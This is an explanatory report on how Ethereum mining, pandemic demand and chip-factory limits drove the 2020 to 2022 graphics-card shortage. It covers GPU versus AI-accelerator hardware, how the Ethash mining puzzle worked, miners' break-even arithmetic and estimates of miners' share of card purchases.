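# Cryptocurrency mining, graphics-card shortages and the supply of AI compute

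## Graphics cards, AI chips and the 2020 to 2022 shortage in outline

From late 2020 into 2022, graphics cards, the circuit boards that produce the images on a gaming computer's screen, were hard to find and sold for well above their makers' recommended prices. The cards were intended for people who play video games, but people in machine learning also bought them to train neural networks, and others bought them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means running a computer in a competition that pays its winners in new coins. Students and small companies without access to a data centre therefore had to compete with miners for the cards they needed for machine learning. There was also a worldwide shortage of computer chips at the time. In September 2022, after years of planning and delay, Ethereum's developers ended mining on the network in a switch called the Merge.

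### What a GPU does

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel. A computer's central processor has a few fast cores that work through varied lists of instructions, while a GPU has thousands of slower cores that carry out the same instruction on many different numbers at once. This works very well for large jobs that split into small, independent pieces, but it helps little when each step needs the result of the last.

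Drawing a game is such a job. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so at 60 frames a second the GPU has to work out about 500 million pixel colours every second, most of them independently.

Neural networks split up in much the same way, because most of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying the rows of one grid of numbers by the columns of another and adding up the products. In a simplified example from a GPU buying guide, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2020) estimates that ordinary GPU cores need 504 clock cycles to multiply two grids of 32 by 32 numbers. Tensor Cores, small circuits that the American chip designer Nvidia adds for this operation, need 235, of which 200 are spent fetching the numbers from the card's main memory. Once the arithmetic is that fast, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Dettmers estimates that Tensor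 Cores are idle about half the time, even when training a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory per second, is therefore one of the best single guides to how fast a card will train a network.

A computer mines cryptocurrency by trying many numbers, one after another, until one solves a puzzle, and no guess depends on any other. Ethereum's version of the puzzle also required constant reading from memory. The graphics-market analyst Jon Peddie says miners chose graphics cards for it because GPUs are closely connected to fast memory (Peddie, *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*).

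### Graphics cards and AI accelerators

A graphics card is a consumer circuit board carrying a GPU and its memory, such as Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080. An AI accelerator is a chip that its maker sells mainly for training or running AI models. Nvidia's flagship accelerator in 2021 was the A100, and Google had designed its own, the TPU. The table compares two graphics cards with the larger version of the A100. The cards' memory figures and list prices (the prices the manufacturer recommends at launch) come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia Ampere's new flagship RTX 3080 costs just $699, launches September 17*. Their calculation speeds come from AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces the GeForce RTX 30 Series*, and the A100's figures come from Nvidia's datasheet (2021).

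| | RTX 3080 | RTX 3090 | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 GB | 24 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 760 GB/s | 936 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s |
| Peak speed on 16-bit matrix arithmetic, trillion operations per second | 119 | 143 | 312 |
| How people bought it | Singly, list price $699 | Singly, list price $1,499 | Inside a server |

A chip's memory size limits which models it can hold. Each parameter, one of the adjustable numbers inside a network, takes two bytes in the usual 16-bit format, so a billion parameters take up 2 GB. Training adds working data that takes up several times more. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 GB, more than four A100s can store.

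Training a model of that size requires many chips, and the links between them then matter as much as the chips themselves. Graphics cards mostly exchange data through the computer's ordinary expansion slots, at up to 64 GB/s. The A100 has a dedicated connection, NVLink, that runs at 600 GB/s. In its HGX server datasheet, Nvidia (2020) offers the A100 through the large computer makers in groups of four or eight connected by NVLink. Dettmers reports that Nvidia also reduced Tensor Core performance on the consumer RTX 30 series and had disabled direct transfers between GPUs on earlier gaming cards.

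There was also a legal barrier, because Nvidia's licence for the driver software that GeForce cards need forbids use in data centres, except for "blockchain processing", which covers mining. The owner of a warehouse full of GeForce cards could therefore mine with them, but would break the licence by using them to train neural networks. Nvidia said this was because it had not built the cards for data centres. According to the trade outlet Data Center Dynamics, many customers saw the restriction as a way to make them pay for Nvidia's similar but more expensive data-centre line. When a start-up asked on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *GeForce Software Licence*, whether it could rent out GeForce servers for machine learning, it was told that Nvidia did not allow it. The start-up named two firms that were already doing so, which suggests that enforcement was loose.

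Around 2021, the A100 and its predecessors went mostly to organisations that ran data centres or rented space in them. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2022 lists cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, consumer internet companies that ran search and recommendations on the chips, and a growing number of other businesses and start-ups (Nvidia, 2022). Researchers without their own accelerator could rent one by the hour from a cloud provider.

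Individual researchers, students and small companies often bought graphics cards. In *Best GPU for Deep Learning in 2022 (so far)* (2022), Lambda, which sells deep-learning machines, recommended the A100 for training across several servers and the RTX 3090 for value for money. In Lambda's 16-bit measurements, the RTX 3090 ran at 58% of the A100's speed on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 38% on BERT-Large, a language model. Within days of the RTX 3090's launch, Kwasny, Friar and Papallo at the company Evolution AI were testing it on neural-network training as the natural replacement for an older 24 GB model (*Benchmarking deep learning workloads with tensorflow on the NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3090*, 2020). Buying guides and single cases like these show who had good reason to want a graphics card, but not how many such buyers there were.

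### From order to finished card

Nvidia designs GPUs but owns no factories. It orders wafers, the silicon discs on which a factory prints many chips at once, from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. Samsung made the GPUs for the RTX 30 cards. Packaging firms such as Amkor and Siliconware then mount each GPU on a substrate, a small base with electrical contacts, and test it. Memory comes separately from Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix. The RTX 3080 and 3090 used a new type of memory that Micron was introducing with them, according to Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 30 Series Graphics Cards* (2020). Card makers such as ASUS, EVGA, Gigabyte, MSI and Zotac put the packaged GPU on a board with its memory, voltage regulators and fans, and sell the cards through distributors and retailers. Nvidia also sells some cards under its own name.

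Making a chip takes months. A finished wafer takes 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks with advanced processes, according to Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, written for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks, so the wait from order to delivered chip can reach 26 weeks. The components trade association ECIA gives a similar range, from 12 weeks to more than six months. Board assembly and shipping take additional time. If Nvidia had ordered more chips at the start of October 2020, after the first RTX 30 cards sold out, the extra cards might have reached shops in the spring of 2021.

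That assumes a factory has room for the order. The industry regards anything above 80% utilisation as full, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) puts monthly utilisation above 95% from December 2020 on. A new factory takes 18 to 24 months to build. The US Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) reports that, for the chips that were hardest to get, the median buyer's inventory fell from 40 days in 2019 to under five in 2021. The worst shortages it found were in older and simpler chips, including those that manage power, and a card maker cannot ship a board that is missing even a cheap part. Nvidia responded by placing orders at least twelve months ahead instead of about six, often with deposits and no right to cancel, so it was committing itself to a guess about demand a year away.

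### Proof of work and proof of stake

A cryptocurrency's ledger is kept by many computers instead of a bank, and they need a rule for deciding who adds the next batch of transactions, called a block. Proof of work secures the ledger by having computers, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle, and paying the winner in new coins. Miners can solve the puzzle only by trial and error, but anyone can check the answer at once. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's hash rate, the number of guesses per second, so a miner who adds graphics cards wins more often. Ethereum's developers aimed for a block about every 13.3 seconds, or some 6,500 a day, so a miner with 1% of the total hash rate could expect to win about 65 of them. To rewrite the ledger, a cheat would have to guess faster than all the other miners combined, and the cost of hardware and electricity makes that impractical.

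Proof of stake secures a cryptocurrency by having holders lock up coins as a deposit, so no mining hardware is needed. These holders, called validators, earn rewards for taking turns to propose blocks and for voting on one another's blocks. Validators who cheat can lose their deposits, a risk that deters cheating as the electricity bill does in mining. On Ethereum, undoing a settled block would destroy more than a third of all deposited coins. Validators don't race to produce blocks, so a second GPU earns them nothing extra, and an ordinary computer with a large disk is enough. Ethereum's developers estimate in their explainer *The Merge* that switching to proof of stake cut the network's energy use by about 99.95%.

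### Why a slow supply makes prices jump

The street price is what buyers actually pay, including on resale sites. It can differ greatly from the list price when the supply of cards cannot change quickly.

Suppose that factories turn out 100 cards a month and the list price is $500. At that price exactly 100 gamers and researchers want one, and ten of them drop out for every $50 that the price rises. Then 40 miners arrive each month, willing to pay up to $1,000 because the card earns them money. There are now 140 buyers for 100 cards. The numbers match again only at $700, where 40 of the original buyers have given up. Extra output would soften the rise, if it came in time:

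| Miners' orders | Cards made per month | Price | Cards left for gamers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $500 | 100 |
| 40 | 100 | $700 | 60 |
| 40 | 120 | $600 | 80 |
| 40 | 140 | $500 | 100 |
| None | 60 | $700 | 60 |

The last row shows a month in which no miners buy cards but a fire cuts output to 60. Gamers and researchers end up exactly as they did in the second row, when miners were buying. For them, both events are supply shocks, meaning sudden changes in how much hardware a group of buyers can get at a given price.

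The price rises more if the original buyers are less willing to drop out. If only five of them dropped out for every $50 increase, the price would have to reach $900 before 40 had gone. The delay can also push the price down. If factories have raised output to 120 cards by the time the miners leave, and each $50 cut attracts ten more buyers, the price has to fall to $400 for all the cards to sell.

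Shops do not always raise prices enough to match demand to supply. If they keep the price at $500, they sell out, and whoever got a card can resell it for $700. Peddie describes automated programs that bought cards for resale during the shortage, and in mid-2021 he found eBay prices at about twice retail almost throughout. He notes that the extra money went to sellers and speculators, and none went to Nvidia or its rival AMD.

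### Timeline, September 2020 to September 2022

- 17 September 2020: Nvidia's RTX 3080 goes on sale, as Burnes announced in *The GeForce RTX 3080 Is Out Now* (2020).
- 24 September 2020: Release date of the RTX 3090; the RTX 3070, at $499, is due in October.
- 1 December 2020: Ethereum's developers start the Beacon Chain, a separate proof-of-stake network that runs beside the mined one.
- December 2020: Use of the world's chip factories passes 95% of capacity.
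- May 2021: Ether, Ethereum's coin, reaches about $4,000, up from $240 a year earlier.
- Mid-2021: Nvidia is by now offering mining-only cards and has slowed mining on many of its new graphics cards.
- September 2021: Chipmakers sell 103 billion chips, a monthly record.
- January 2022: The US Department of Commerce reports that demand for chips still far exceeds supply.
- 7 April 2022: Resellers are asking two to three times list price on eBay, Peddie writes in SIGGRAPH's *GPUs Are Everywhere* (2022).
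- 11 August 2022: Developers aim for a Merge in the week of 15 September, as Locke reports in *Ethereum developers suggest 'merge' on track for September 15* (2022).
- 24 August 2022: The Ethereum Foundation's *Mainnet Merge Announcement* (2022) gives a window of 10 to 20 September.
- 15 September 2022: The Merge takes place, and mining on Ethereum ends.

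## How Ethereum mining used graphics cards and what a card earned

Ethereum's mining puzzle was a calculation called Ethash. It consists mostly of reading from memory, which graphics cards do quickly. This also makes a card's mining speed, and therefore its income, fairly easy to work out.

### One attempt at the puzzle

Before mining, a computer loaded a large table of random-looking data, the same for every miner, into the graphics card's memory. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, which specifies the calculation in code, sets the table's initial size at 1 GiB (about 1.07 GB) and its growth at about 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks. At 6,500 blocks a day, miners needed a new table every four to five days, and the table grew by about two-thirds of a gigabyte a year. By 2021 mining required more than 4 GB of memory, which ruled out older cards such as the 4 GB version of AMD's RX 570, according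 to Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)* (2021).

One attempt then goes as follows:

1. The miner's computer takes a short summary of the proposed block and adds a nonce, a number it can choose freely. It runs both through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The result is 64 bytes long, and two copies of it side by side form a 128-byte working value called the mix.
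2. The card calculates a position in the table from the mix and reads the 128 bytes at that position.
3. It blends those bytes into the mix with some simple arithmetic.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made 64 reads. Each position depends on the data from the read before, so the card cannot look up the positions in advance.
5. It compresses the mix to 32 bytes and hashes it together with the result of step 1, which gives the final number.
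6. If the final number is below a target, the miner has found a valid block. If not, the miner tries another nonce.

The network lowers the target when blocks arrive too quickly and raises it when they arrive too slowly, so blocks keep coming at a regular pace.

A computer can check a winning answer without storing the table. It recomputes the few entries used in that attempt from a much smaller set of data, initially 16 MiB. Each 64-byte entry takes 256 lookups in the smaller set, which is fast enough for a single check. A miner who did this for every attempt would have to read 256 times as much data, so miners store the whole table.

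### Why specialised chips gained so little

Bitcoin miners also used graphics cards at first. Specialised chips called ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits) have displaced graphics cards in Bitcoin mining since 2013, according to research cited by Wilson (2022) in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*. *EIP-1057*, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal to replace Ethash, explains why ASICs are so efficient at Bitcoin's puzzle, which is a fixed sequence of additions and logical operations. A GPU has to fetch an instruction, decode it, read the data and write back the result for each operation. An ASIC has the sequence built into its wiring and skips nearly all of those steps. The proposal estimates that an ASIC can be about 1,000 times as efficient as ordinary hardware at Bitcoin's puzzle, but only about twice as efficient at Ethash.

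The difference comes from the table, which is too large to fit on the processor chip. A specialised Ethash machine can leave out the graphics circuits, but its maker still has to buy much the same separate memory chips that go on graphics cards. Ethereum's page *Mining algorithms* adds that the memory industry has spent billions of dollars on making random reads fast, leaving little for a mining company to improve. Ren and Devadas (2017), in *Bandwidth Hard Functions for ASIC Resistance*, argue that specialised chips use far less energy than ordinary processors for arithmetic, but about the same amount to read memory.

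Early Ethereum machines fit this account. BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, estimates in *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* that a high-end GPU used 600 joules for a billion Bitcoin attempts, about 6,000 times as much as the 0.1 joules or so used by a specialised machine. For the same number of Ethereum attempts, a GPU used 6,250 joules, only 1.4 times as much as the 4,444 used by the new Antminer E3. BitMEX calls these figures crude, but no plausible error would eliminate the difference between the two ratios.

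Ethash did not keep specialised machines out completely. The Chinese company Bitmain released one in 2018, as *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021) notes, and EIP-1057 suggests that such machines may have supplied as much as 40% of the network's hash rate. EIP-1057 was a proposal to replace Ethash because of these machines, so its figure is best read as an upper estimate. Ethereum kept using Ethash until mining ended.

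Ethereum's founders had chosen this design so that people could mine with hardware they already owned. It also meant that anyone wanting to mine on a larger scale mostly had to buy more graphics cards. *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (Karakostas, Kiayias and colleagues, 2019) notes that, with memory-heavy puzzles in general, miners can expand only by buying more general-purpose hardware where no specialised machine exists. Ethereum's boom therefore raised demand for cards that gamers and researchers also wanted, whereas Bitcoin's mostly affected machines used only for mining.

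### The speed limit

Each attempt makes 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in total. Nvidia's technical paper on the chip in the RTX 3080 gives the card's memory bandwidth as 760 GB/s. The most attempts it can make per second is therefore

760,000,000,000 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 92.8 million,

or about 93 MH/s (million hashes, meaning attempts, per second).

The reads within one attempt must happen in order, so a card working on one attempt at a time would leave its memory idle between reads. Mining programs avoid this by running many attempts in parallel, which suits a GPU's thousands of cores. Xilinx's *Ethash Kernel*, a design for the company's reprogrammable chips, also works this way. It starts the first read for a whole batch of attempts, then the second, and so on.

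Wilson lists the RTX 3080 at 97.88 MH/s, a figure from the mining site Minerstat. That is 5% above the limit at the memory's rated speed and would take 802 GB/s of bandwidth. Miners could reach it by running the memory faster. The card's memory is rated at 19 gigabits per second on each of 320 data lines. Tom's Hardware raised that to 20, which gives 800 GB/s and a limit of 97.7 MH/s. *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Micron (Medium Overclock)* (2023), by the mining-software company Kryptex, lists a card going from 82 to 98.9 MH/s with a higher memory setting.

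The same division predicts the speed of other cards. The table compares it with what Tom's Hardware measured after tuning each card:

| Card | Bandwidth after tuning | Calculated limit | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | 512 GB/s | 62.5 MH/s | 60.6 MH/s |
| RTX 3070 | 512 GB/s | 62.5 MH/s | 61.3 MH/s |
| AMD RX 6800 | 550 GB/s | 67.2 MH/s | 64.6 MH/s |
| AMD RX 6900 XT | 550 GB/s | 67.2 MH/s | 64.6 MH/s |
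| RTX 3080 | 800 GB/s | 97.7 MH/s | 93.9 MH/s |

All five cards run at 96 to 98% of the limit. The RX 6900 XT has a third more processing units than the RX 6800 but mines no faster. Tom's Hardware also found that an RTX 3070 mined just as fast with its GPU at 960 MHz as at 1,900 MHz, while using much less power. Miners therefore slowed the processor down and sped the memory up. Heat was the main obstacle. Nvidia's own version of the RTX 3090 stayed at about 106 MH/s, below its limit of 114, because its memory got too hot.

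### What machine learning needs from the same card

Some machine-learning work is also limited by memory bandwidth. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. The investment newsletter UncoverAlpha estimates the maximum speed for a single user by dividing the memory bandwidth by the size of the model, the same calculation as for mining. A model with three billion parameters takes up 6 GB, so an RTX 3080 could generate at most about 127 tokens a second.

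Other tasks use each number many times after reading it from memory, so the speed of the matrix arithmetic matters more. When a model processes a user's question, it can handle hundreds of tokens together and run close to the chip's peak calculation speed, according to ZeroEntropy's *GPU Memory Hierarchy*. A chip with 32 answers in progress likewise reads the parameters once to produce 32 tokens. Each answer also needs its own memory, so memory size limits how many users one chip can serve at once. Training needs fast arithmetic because it processes many examples together, enough memory for the model and its working data, and enough bandwidth to keep the Tensor Cores busy.

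Mining needs only memory bandwidth and enough memory to hold the table, so most of what makes a data-centre GPU expensive is wasted on it. Nvidia's A40, a data-centre card, has the same type of GPU as the RTX 3080 and nearly five times the memory, at 48 GB. But its bandwidth of 696 GB/s limits it to 85 MH/s, so it would mine more slowly than the RTX 3080.

The larger A100 has 2,039 GB/s of memory bandwidth and could reach 249 MH/s at best, as much as 2.7 RTX 3080s at their rated memory speed. Even at the inflated street prices of mid-2021, 2.7 RTX 3080s cost about $4,500, and an A100 cost far more. The A100's GPU has 54 billion transistors against the RTX 3080's 28.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive*, but extra arithmetic circuits are of little use when memory bandwidth limits the hash rate. Miners therefore competed with machine-learning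 users for graphics cards but had little reason to bid for the accelerators in large data centres.

### The most a miner should pay

A miner breaks even on a card if it earns back its price before it stops being useful:

**break-even price = (coins per day × coin price − electricity per day) × days of mining + resale value**

The coins per day are an average. Each Ethereum block paid two new coins plus users' fees, and a single RTX 3080 would have found a block only about once every two years. Most miners joined pools, which gave them a steady income by splitting the rewards among members by hash rate.

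Wilson's figures allow a worked example. On 2 September 2021 an RTX 3080 earned about 0.0031 ether a day, worth $11.75. Over the three months before that, new RTX 3080s sold for an average of $1,661 on the resale site StockX, against a list price of $699. A tuned card draws about 230 watts, or 5.5 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $0.55 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That leaves $11.20 a day:

- at the street price, $1,661 ÷ $11.20 ≈ 148 days to pay back the card;
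- at the list price, $699 ÷ $11.20 ≈ 62 days.

These results are approximate, because the price is a summer average and the earnings are from a single day. They also leave out pool fees and the power used by the rest of the computer. The table shows how the answer changes under other conditions:

| Conditions | Earnings per day after electricity | Payback at street price | Payback at list price |
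|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 figures | $11.20 | 148 days | 62 days |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $10.65 | 156 days | 66 days |
| Ether loses half its value | $5.33 | 312 days | 131 days |
| Ether loses half its value and the card earns half as many coins | $2.39 | 696 days | 293 days |

At these prices, electricity had little effect on a card's payback time, but the value of ether had a large one. Resale value could also shorten the payback time. A miner who paid $1,661 and expected to sell the card later for its list price of $699 had to earn back only $962, which took 86 days. Specialised mining machines offered less protection because only other miners would buy them.

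The same arithmetic explains why miners were willing to pay resellers. Every day without a card cost a miner $11.20 in lost earnings. If the wait for a card at list price was longer than 86 days, paying a reseller the extra $962 and mining at once was cheaper. Similarly, Berengueres (2018), in *Valuation of Crypto-Currency Mining Operations*, found that a delivery delay of 140 days more than halved the coins a Bitcoin Cash mining machine would ever earn, since a mining machine earns most in its first months. Gamers and students who waited for a card lost time with it, but no income of this kind.

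If the September earnings had lasted for a year, a buyer could have paid about $4,100 plus the card's resale value and broken even, but cards sold for far less. Buyers seem to have expected earnings to fall or stop well before the year was up, and Ethereum's developers had already announced that mining would end.

Wilson turns this reasoning into a simple model. If miners are the buyers who set the price of a card, its price should depend on its hash rate, so different cards should cost about the same per MH/s. The list prices and street prices in Wilson's data work out as follows:

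| Card | List price per MH/s | Street price per MH/s | Street price compared with list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $6.63 | $17.05 | 257% |
| RTX 3070 | $8.08 | $17.85 | 221% |
| RTX 3080 | $7.14 | $16.97 | 238% |
| RTX 3090 | $12.37 | $19.05 | 154% |

The most expensive card per MH/s cost 87% more than the cheapest at list prices, but only 12% more at street prices. Miners bidding for all four cards would narrow the gap in this way, although shortages and resellers also affected prices. Wilson also found that the prices of the two cards with the cheapest hash rate, the RTX 3080 and RTX 3060 Ti, rose and fell with the price of ether.

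The RTX 3090 had the smallest markup. Its 24 GB of memory made it attractive for machine learning, but miners could use only a fraction of that. A researcher who needed the extra memory still paid $2,308 on average for a card with a list price of $1,499.

### More miners, smaller shares

Earnings like these attract more miners, but the network does not pay out more coins when they arrive. It produces about 6,500 blocks a day however many cards are mining. If the number of cards doubles, blocks come twice as fast for a while, the network lowers the target, and the pace returns to normal. Each card then earns half as many coins as before. In other words,

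**coins per day = (the card's hash rate ÷ the network's hash rate) × coins the network pays per day**.

Berengueres's payback calculation assumes that a machine earns fewer coins each day as the network grows. In his fastest scenario, the network's hash rate rises by 0.45% a day, a rate that Bitcoin had reached at times, and doubles in about five months. If the RTX 3080's September 2021 earnings had shrunk at that rate while ether kept its value, payback would have taken about 262 days instead of 148 at the street price, and 75 instead of 62 at list price. After about 680 days, the card would no longer have covered its electricity, having earned about $2,100 in total. Under these assumptions, a buyer could not have broken even on a card bought for more than $2,100 plus its resale value, however long mining continued.

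Berengueres's example is a machine with eight AMD RX 580 cards, which cost $6,756. With the network growing at this rate and electricity at Amsterdam prices, he calculated that the machine would never earn back its cost, measured in ether, and that buying ether with the money instead would have yielded more than twice as much. If ether's price rose, the miner could still make a profit in dollars, and might mistakenly attribute the gain to mining rather than to the price rise.

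A rising coin price can offset the effect of new miners for some time. If the price of ether and the network's hash rate both double, each card earns the same number of dollars as before. A shortage of cards also keeps earnings higher for longer for those who already have them, because miners cannot add hardware as fast as they would like. When the price of ether stops rising, new cards continue to reduce everyone's share of the rewards.

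Miners' earnings eventually fell. Tom's Hardware reported that an RTX 3080 or 3090 could once make more than $10 a day, but in a later update of its guide, an RTX 3090 typically made less than $4. A new card that might have paid for itself in a few months now needed more than a year. The guide does not separate the effect of new miners from that of the price of ether. Miners could also use their cards for other coins. In February 2021, an RTX 3060 could make about $6.50 a day from two smaller cryptocurrencies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7*. But these also paid out a limited number of coins, so earnings per card would have fallen there too if many miners had switched from Ethereum.

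When mining earnings fall, people become reluctant to buy cards long before existing miners switch theirs off. At earnings of $2.39 a day, hardly anyone would pay $1,661 for an RTX 3080. Someone who already owned one would still make money by running it, because its income would cover the electricity until it had fallen 95% from the September 2021 level. The owner could also sell the card, but that made sense only if a buyer would pay more than it could still earn.

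## How much of the shortage mining caused

Miners probably bought between 6% and 20% of the desktop graphics cards shipped in early 2021, and a larger share of the fast ones. Their purchases pushed prices up. But people stuck at home also wanted more cards than usual, and factories could not make enough. No study has cleanly separated the effect of mining from the effect of this other demand.

### Two explanations

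Miners could outbid most gamers and students because an RTX 3080 earned back its price in about five months, even at mid-2021 resale prices. Ethereum's total hash rate rose from 285 trillion hashes per second (TH/s) on 30 November 2020 (The Block, *Ethereum's mining difficulty and hashrate touch new all-time highs. Here's why*, 2020) to 633 TH/s by 19 May 2021 (CoinDesk, *Ethereum Hashrate Reaches All-Time High*, 2021).

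Card prices also rose. Between 28 April and 12 May 2021, RTX 30 cards sold on eBay for 2.1 to 3.5 times their list prices, and an RTX 3080 cost $2,235 on average, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023). Even the outdated AMD RX 590, which came out in 2018 and mines at only 27 MH/s, rose from an average price of $450 to $850 after November 2020, according to *Green NFTs* (2022). The Economist's *Crypto-miners are probably to blame for the graphics-chip shortage* reported that second-hand card prices moved almost in lockstep with the price of ether.

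The rival explanation is that demand for computers during the lockdowns caused the shortage, even without miners. The RTX 3080 sold out at its launch in September 2020, before ether's steep rise that October and November. Dow (2021) notes in *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1’2021* that home computers became the centre of working life during the lockdowns and often the main source of entertainment. Notebooks compete with graphics cards for factory time and parts, and notebook shipments reached a record 89 million in the first quarter of 2021, up 49% in a year, according to Jon Peddie Research's *GPU shipments soar in Q1 year over year* (2021).

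Supply could not keep up with this demand. Chip factories were already full, and the pandemic had temporarily closed many other factories, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). Peddie reports that the prices of some graphics-card parts had risen by as much as 70% since the start of 2021. Nvidia's outstanding orders and long-term commitments to suppliers grew from $2.54 billion to $9 billion in the year to January 2022, and its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* attributes the growth to longer lead times. Resellers then used automated programs to buy up the cards that reached shops.

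Peddie doubts that working from home explains much. He argues that it could not have raised part prices by 70%, and that suppliers should have met the extra demand by mid-2021. But voltage regulators and capacitors go into almost all electronics, so miners' purchases of graphics cards are even less likely to explain why the prices of these parts rose.

Both explanations can be true at once, and then the blame does not divide neatly. Take again the imaginary market of 100 buyers a month at $500, ten of whom drop out for every $50 that the price rises. Lockdowns add 30 buyers, mining adds 40 who will pay almost anything, and factories can make at most 120 cards:

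| Extra buyers | Price |
|---|---|
| None | $500 |
| 30 people at home | $550 |
| 40 miners | $600 |
| Both groups | $750 |

Without the miners, the price would be $200 lower, which is 80% of the increase, and without the extra people at home during the pandemic, it would be $150 lower, which is 60%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the factories had some spare capacity and could have met most of the demand from either group alone. Mining and the pandemic can therefore each be blamed for most of the rise.

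### Counting cards against PCs

According to the best-known estimate, which Peddie made in June 2021, miners and speculators bought about 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of that year, or roughly 700,000 cards worth about $500 million.

Peddie started from the attach rate, the number of graphics cards sold for every PC sold. It fell from 100% in the 1980s to about 34% by 2014, as more PCs used the graphics built into their main processor. In the mining boom of 2016 to 2018 it jumped to as much as 70%. It later dropped to 25%, then rose to 50% in the new boom. Serious miners put many cards into one purpose-built machine instead of buying a PC for each, so Peddie attributes card sales above the normal trend to them. If the trend were 37.5 cards per 100 PCs, for example, and shops sold 50, the extra 12.5 would be a quarter of all cards sold.

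Peddie's 25% is miners' share of high-end and midrange desktop cards, the ones most useful to them. It leaves out notebooks and workstations. If 700,000 cards are a quarter of this group, the group contained about 2.8 million. Dow reports that Peddie's firm counted 11.8 million graphics cards of all kinds in the same quarter, and 700,000 is about 6% of that. Headlines such as Digital Trends' *25% of the GPUs sold in the first part of 2021* (2021) therefore make miners' share of the whole market look about four times as large as Peddie's figures imply.

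Peddie admits several weaknesses. The general shortage of parts made the model less precise than it had been in 2017. Some amateurs did buy PCs for mining, and the model cannot detect gamers who mined in their spare time. His total also includes speculators who resold cards, some of which ended up with gamers.

The result depends heavily on the choice of trend. If Peddie had treated the recent low of 25% as normal, the same calculation would have assigned half of the cards to miners. The attach rate also rises when people buy fewer PCs. According to Dow, card shipments grew by 7.1% from the previous quarter while the market for desktop processors shrank by 23.1%. The number of cards per processor therefore rose by 39%, mostly because the processor market shrank. The method also counts a gamer who puts a new card into an old PC as a miner, and many gamers wanted to upgrade this way a few months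 after the launch of a much faster generation.

The $500 million estimate is even less reliable. Peddie warns that prices were changing too quickly to put a market value on miners' purchases. His estimate comes to about $714 a card, while Dow's totals give an average of about $1,060 for all graphics cards. At that average, 700,000 cards would have cost about $740 million.

### Counting from the hash rate

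Ethereum's hash rate provides a check that does not depend on PC sales. Nobody can measure it directly, but the puzzle's difficulty and the time between blocks give a good estimate (McDonald, 2021, *Ethereum Emissions*). If the hash rate rises, miners must have switched on more hardware.

On 23 March 2021 the network was running at about 470 TH/s, according to F2Pool's *Bitcoin difficulty and hashrate hit new all-time highs* (2021). That is 185 TH/s more than on 30 November, 113 days earlier. Spread evenly, the growth comes to about 147 TH/s for a 90-day quarter. Dividing by the speed of one card gives the number of cards needed:

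| If every added card were | Speed | Cards added in a quarter | Compared with all 11.8 million cards shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| An RTX 3080 | 98 MH/s | 1.5 million | 13% |
| An RTX 3060 Ti or similar | 60 MH/s | 2.5 million | 21% |
| An AMD RX 590 | 27 MH/s | 5.4 million | 46% |

The middle row is the most reasonable for new cards. It gives 2.5 million cards, three and a half times Peddie's estimate of 700,000. At 60 MH/s each, 700,000 cards would have supplied only 42 TH/s, or 29% of the growth. Even if they had all been RTX 3090s, they would have supplied less than 60% of it.

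Old cards could account for part of the difference. Nvidia said in its February 2021 *Earnings Call Transcript* that it suspected the growth came from miners reactivating old equipment as well as from new GPUs and specialised machines. Many old cards were still running. On 15 November 2021, the mining software HiveOS reported that 55% of its users' GPUs were from Nvidia and the rest from AMD. McDonald notes that the RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, and that the RX 580, which miners were already using in 2018, made up 33% of the AMD cards. The old RX 580 therefore made up about 15% of all the GPUs, compared with about 9% for the new RTX 3070.

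But old cards cannot explain all of the network's growth. Its hash rate was already at a record on 30 November 2020, which limits how much equipment from earlier booms could still have been unused. McDonald also calculates from HiveOS data that the average GPU's hash rate per watt rose by 45% between April 2020 and November 2021, so miners must have added many newer, more efficient cards.

Specialised machines also mined Ethereum. The Block reported that the Chinese company Innosilicon was selling a 500 MH/s machine in late 2020 and planned a 720 MH/s version for that December. A 500 MH/s machine mines about as fast as eight RTX 3060 Tis, although McDonald found that one miner's 300 or so older Innosilicon machines typically ran at only 374 MH/s each. Some miners used gaming laptops, which Peddie's count leaves out.

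Gamers who mined on the side seem to have mattered less. McDonald analysed about 69,000 computers a day in one mining pool in late 2021. Those with less than 100 MH/s, typically from a single card, made up 31% of the computers but supplied only 3% of the hash rate. Those with more than 350 MH/s, often from about six cards, supplied 74% of it. This supports Peddie's assumption that most mining took place on dedicated machines, at least in that pool.

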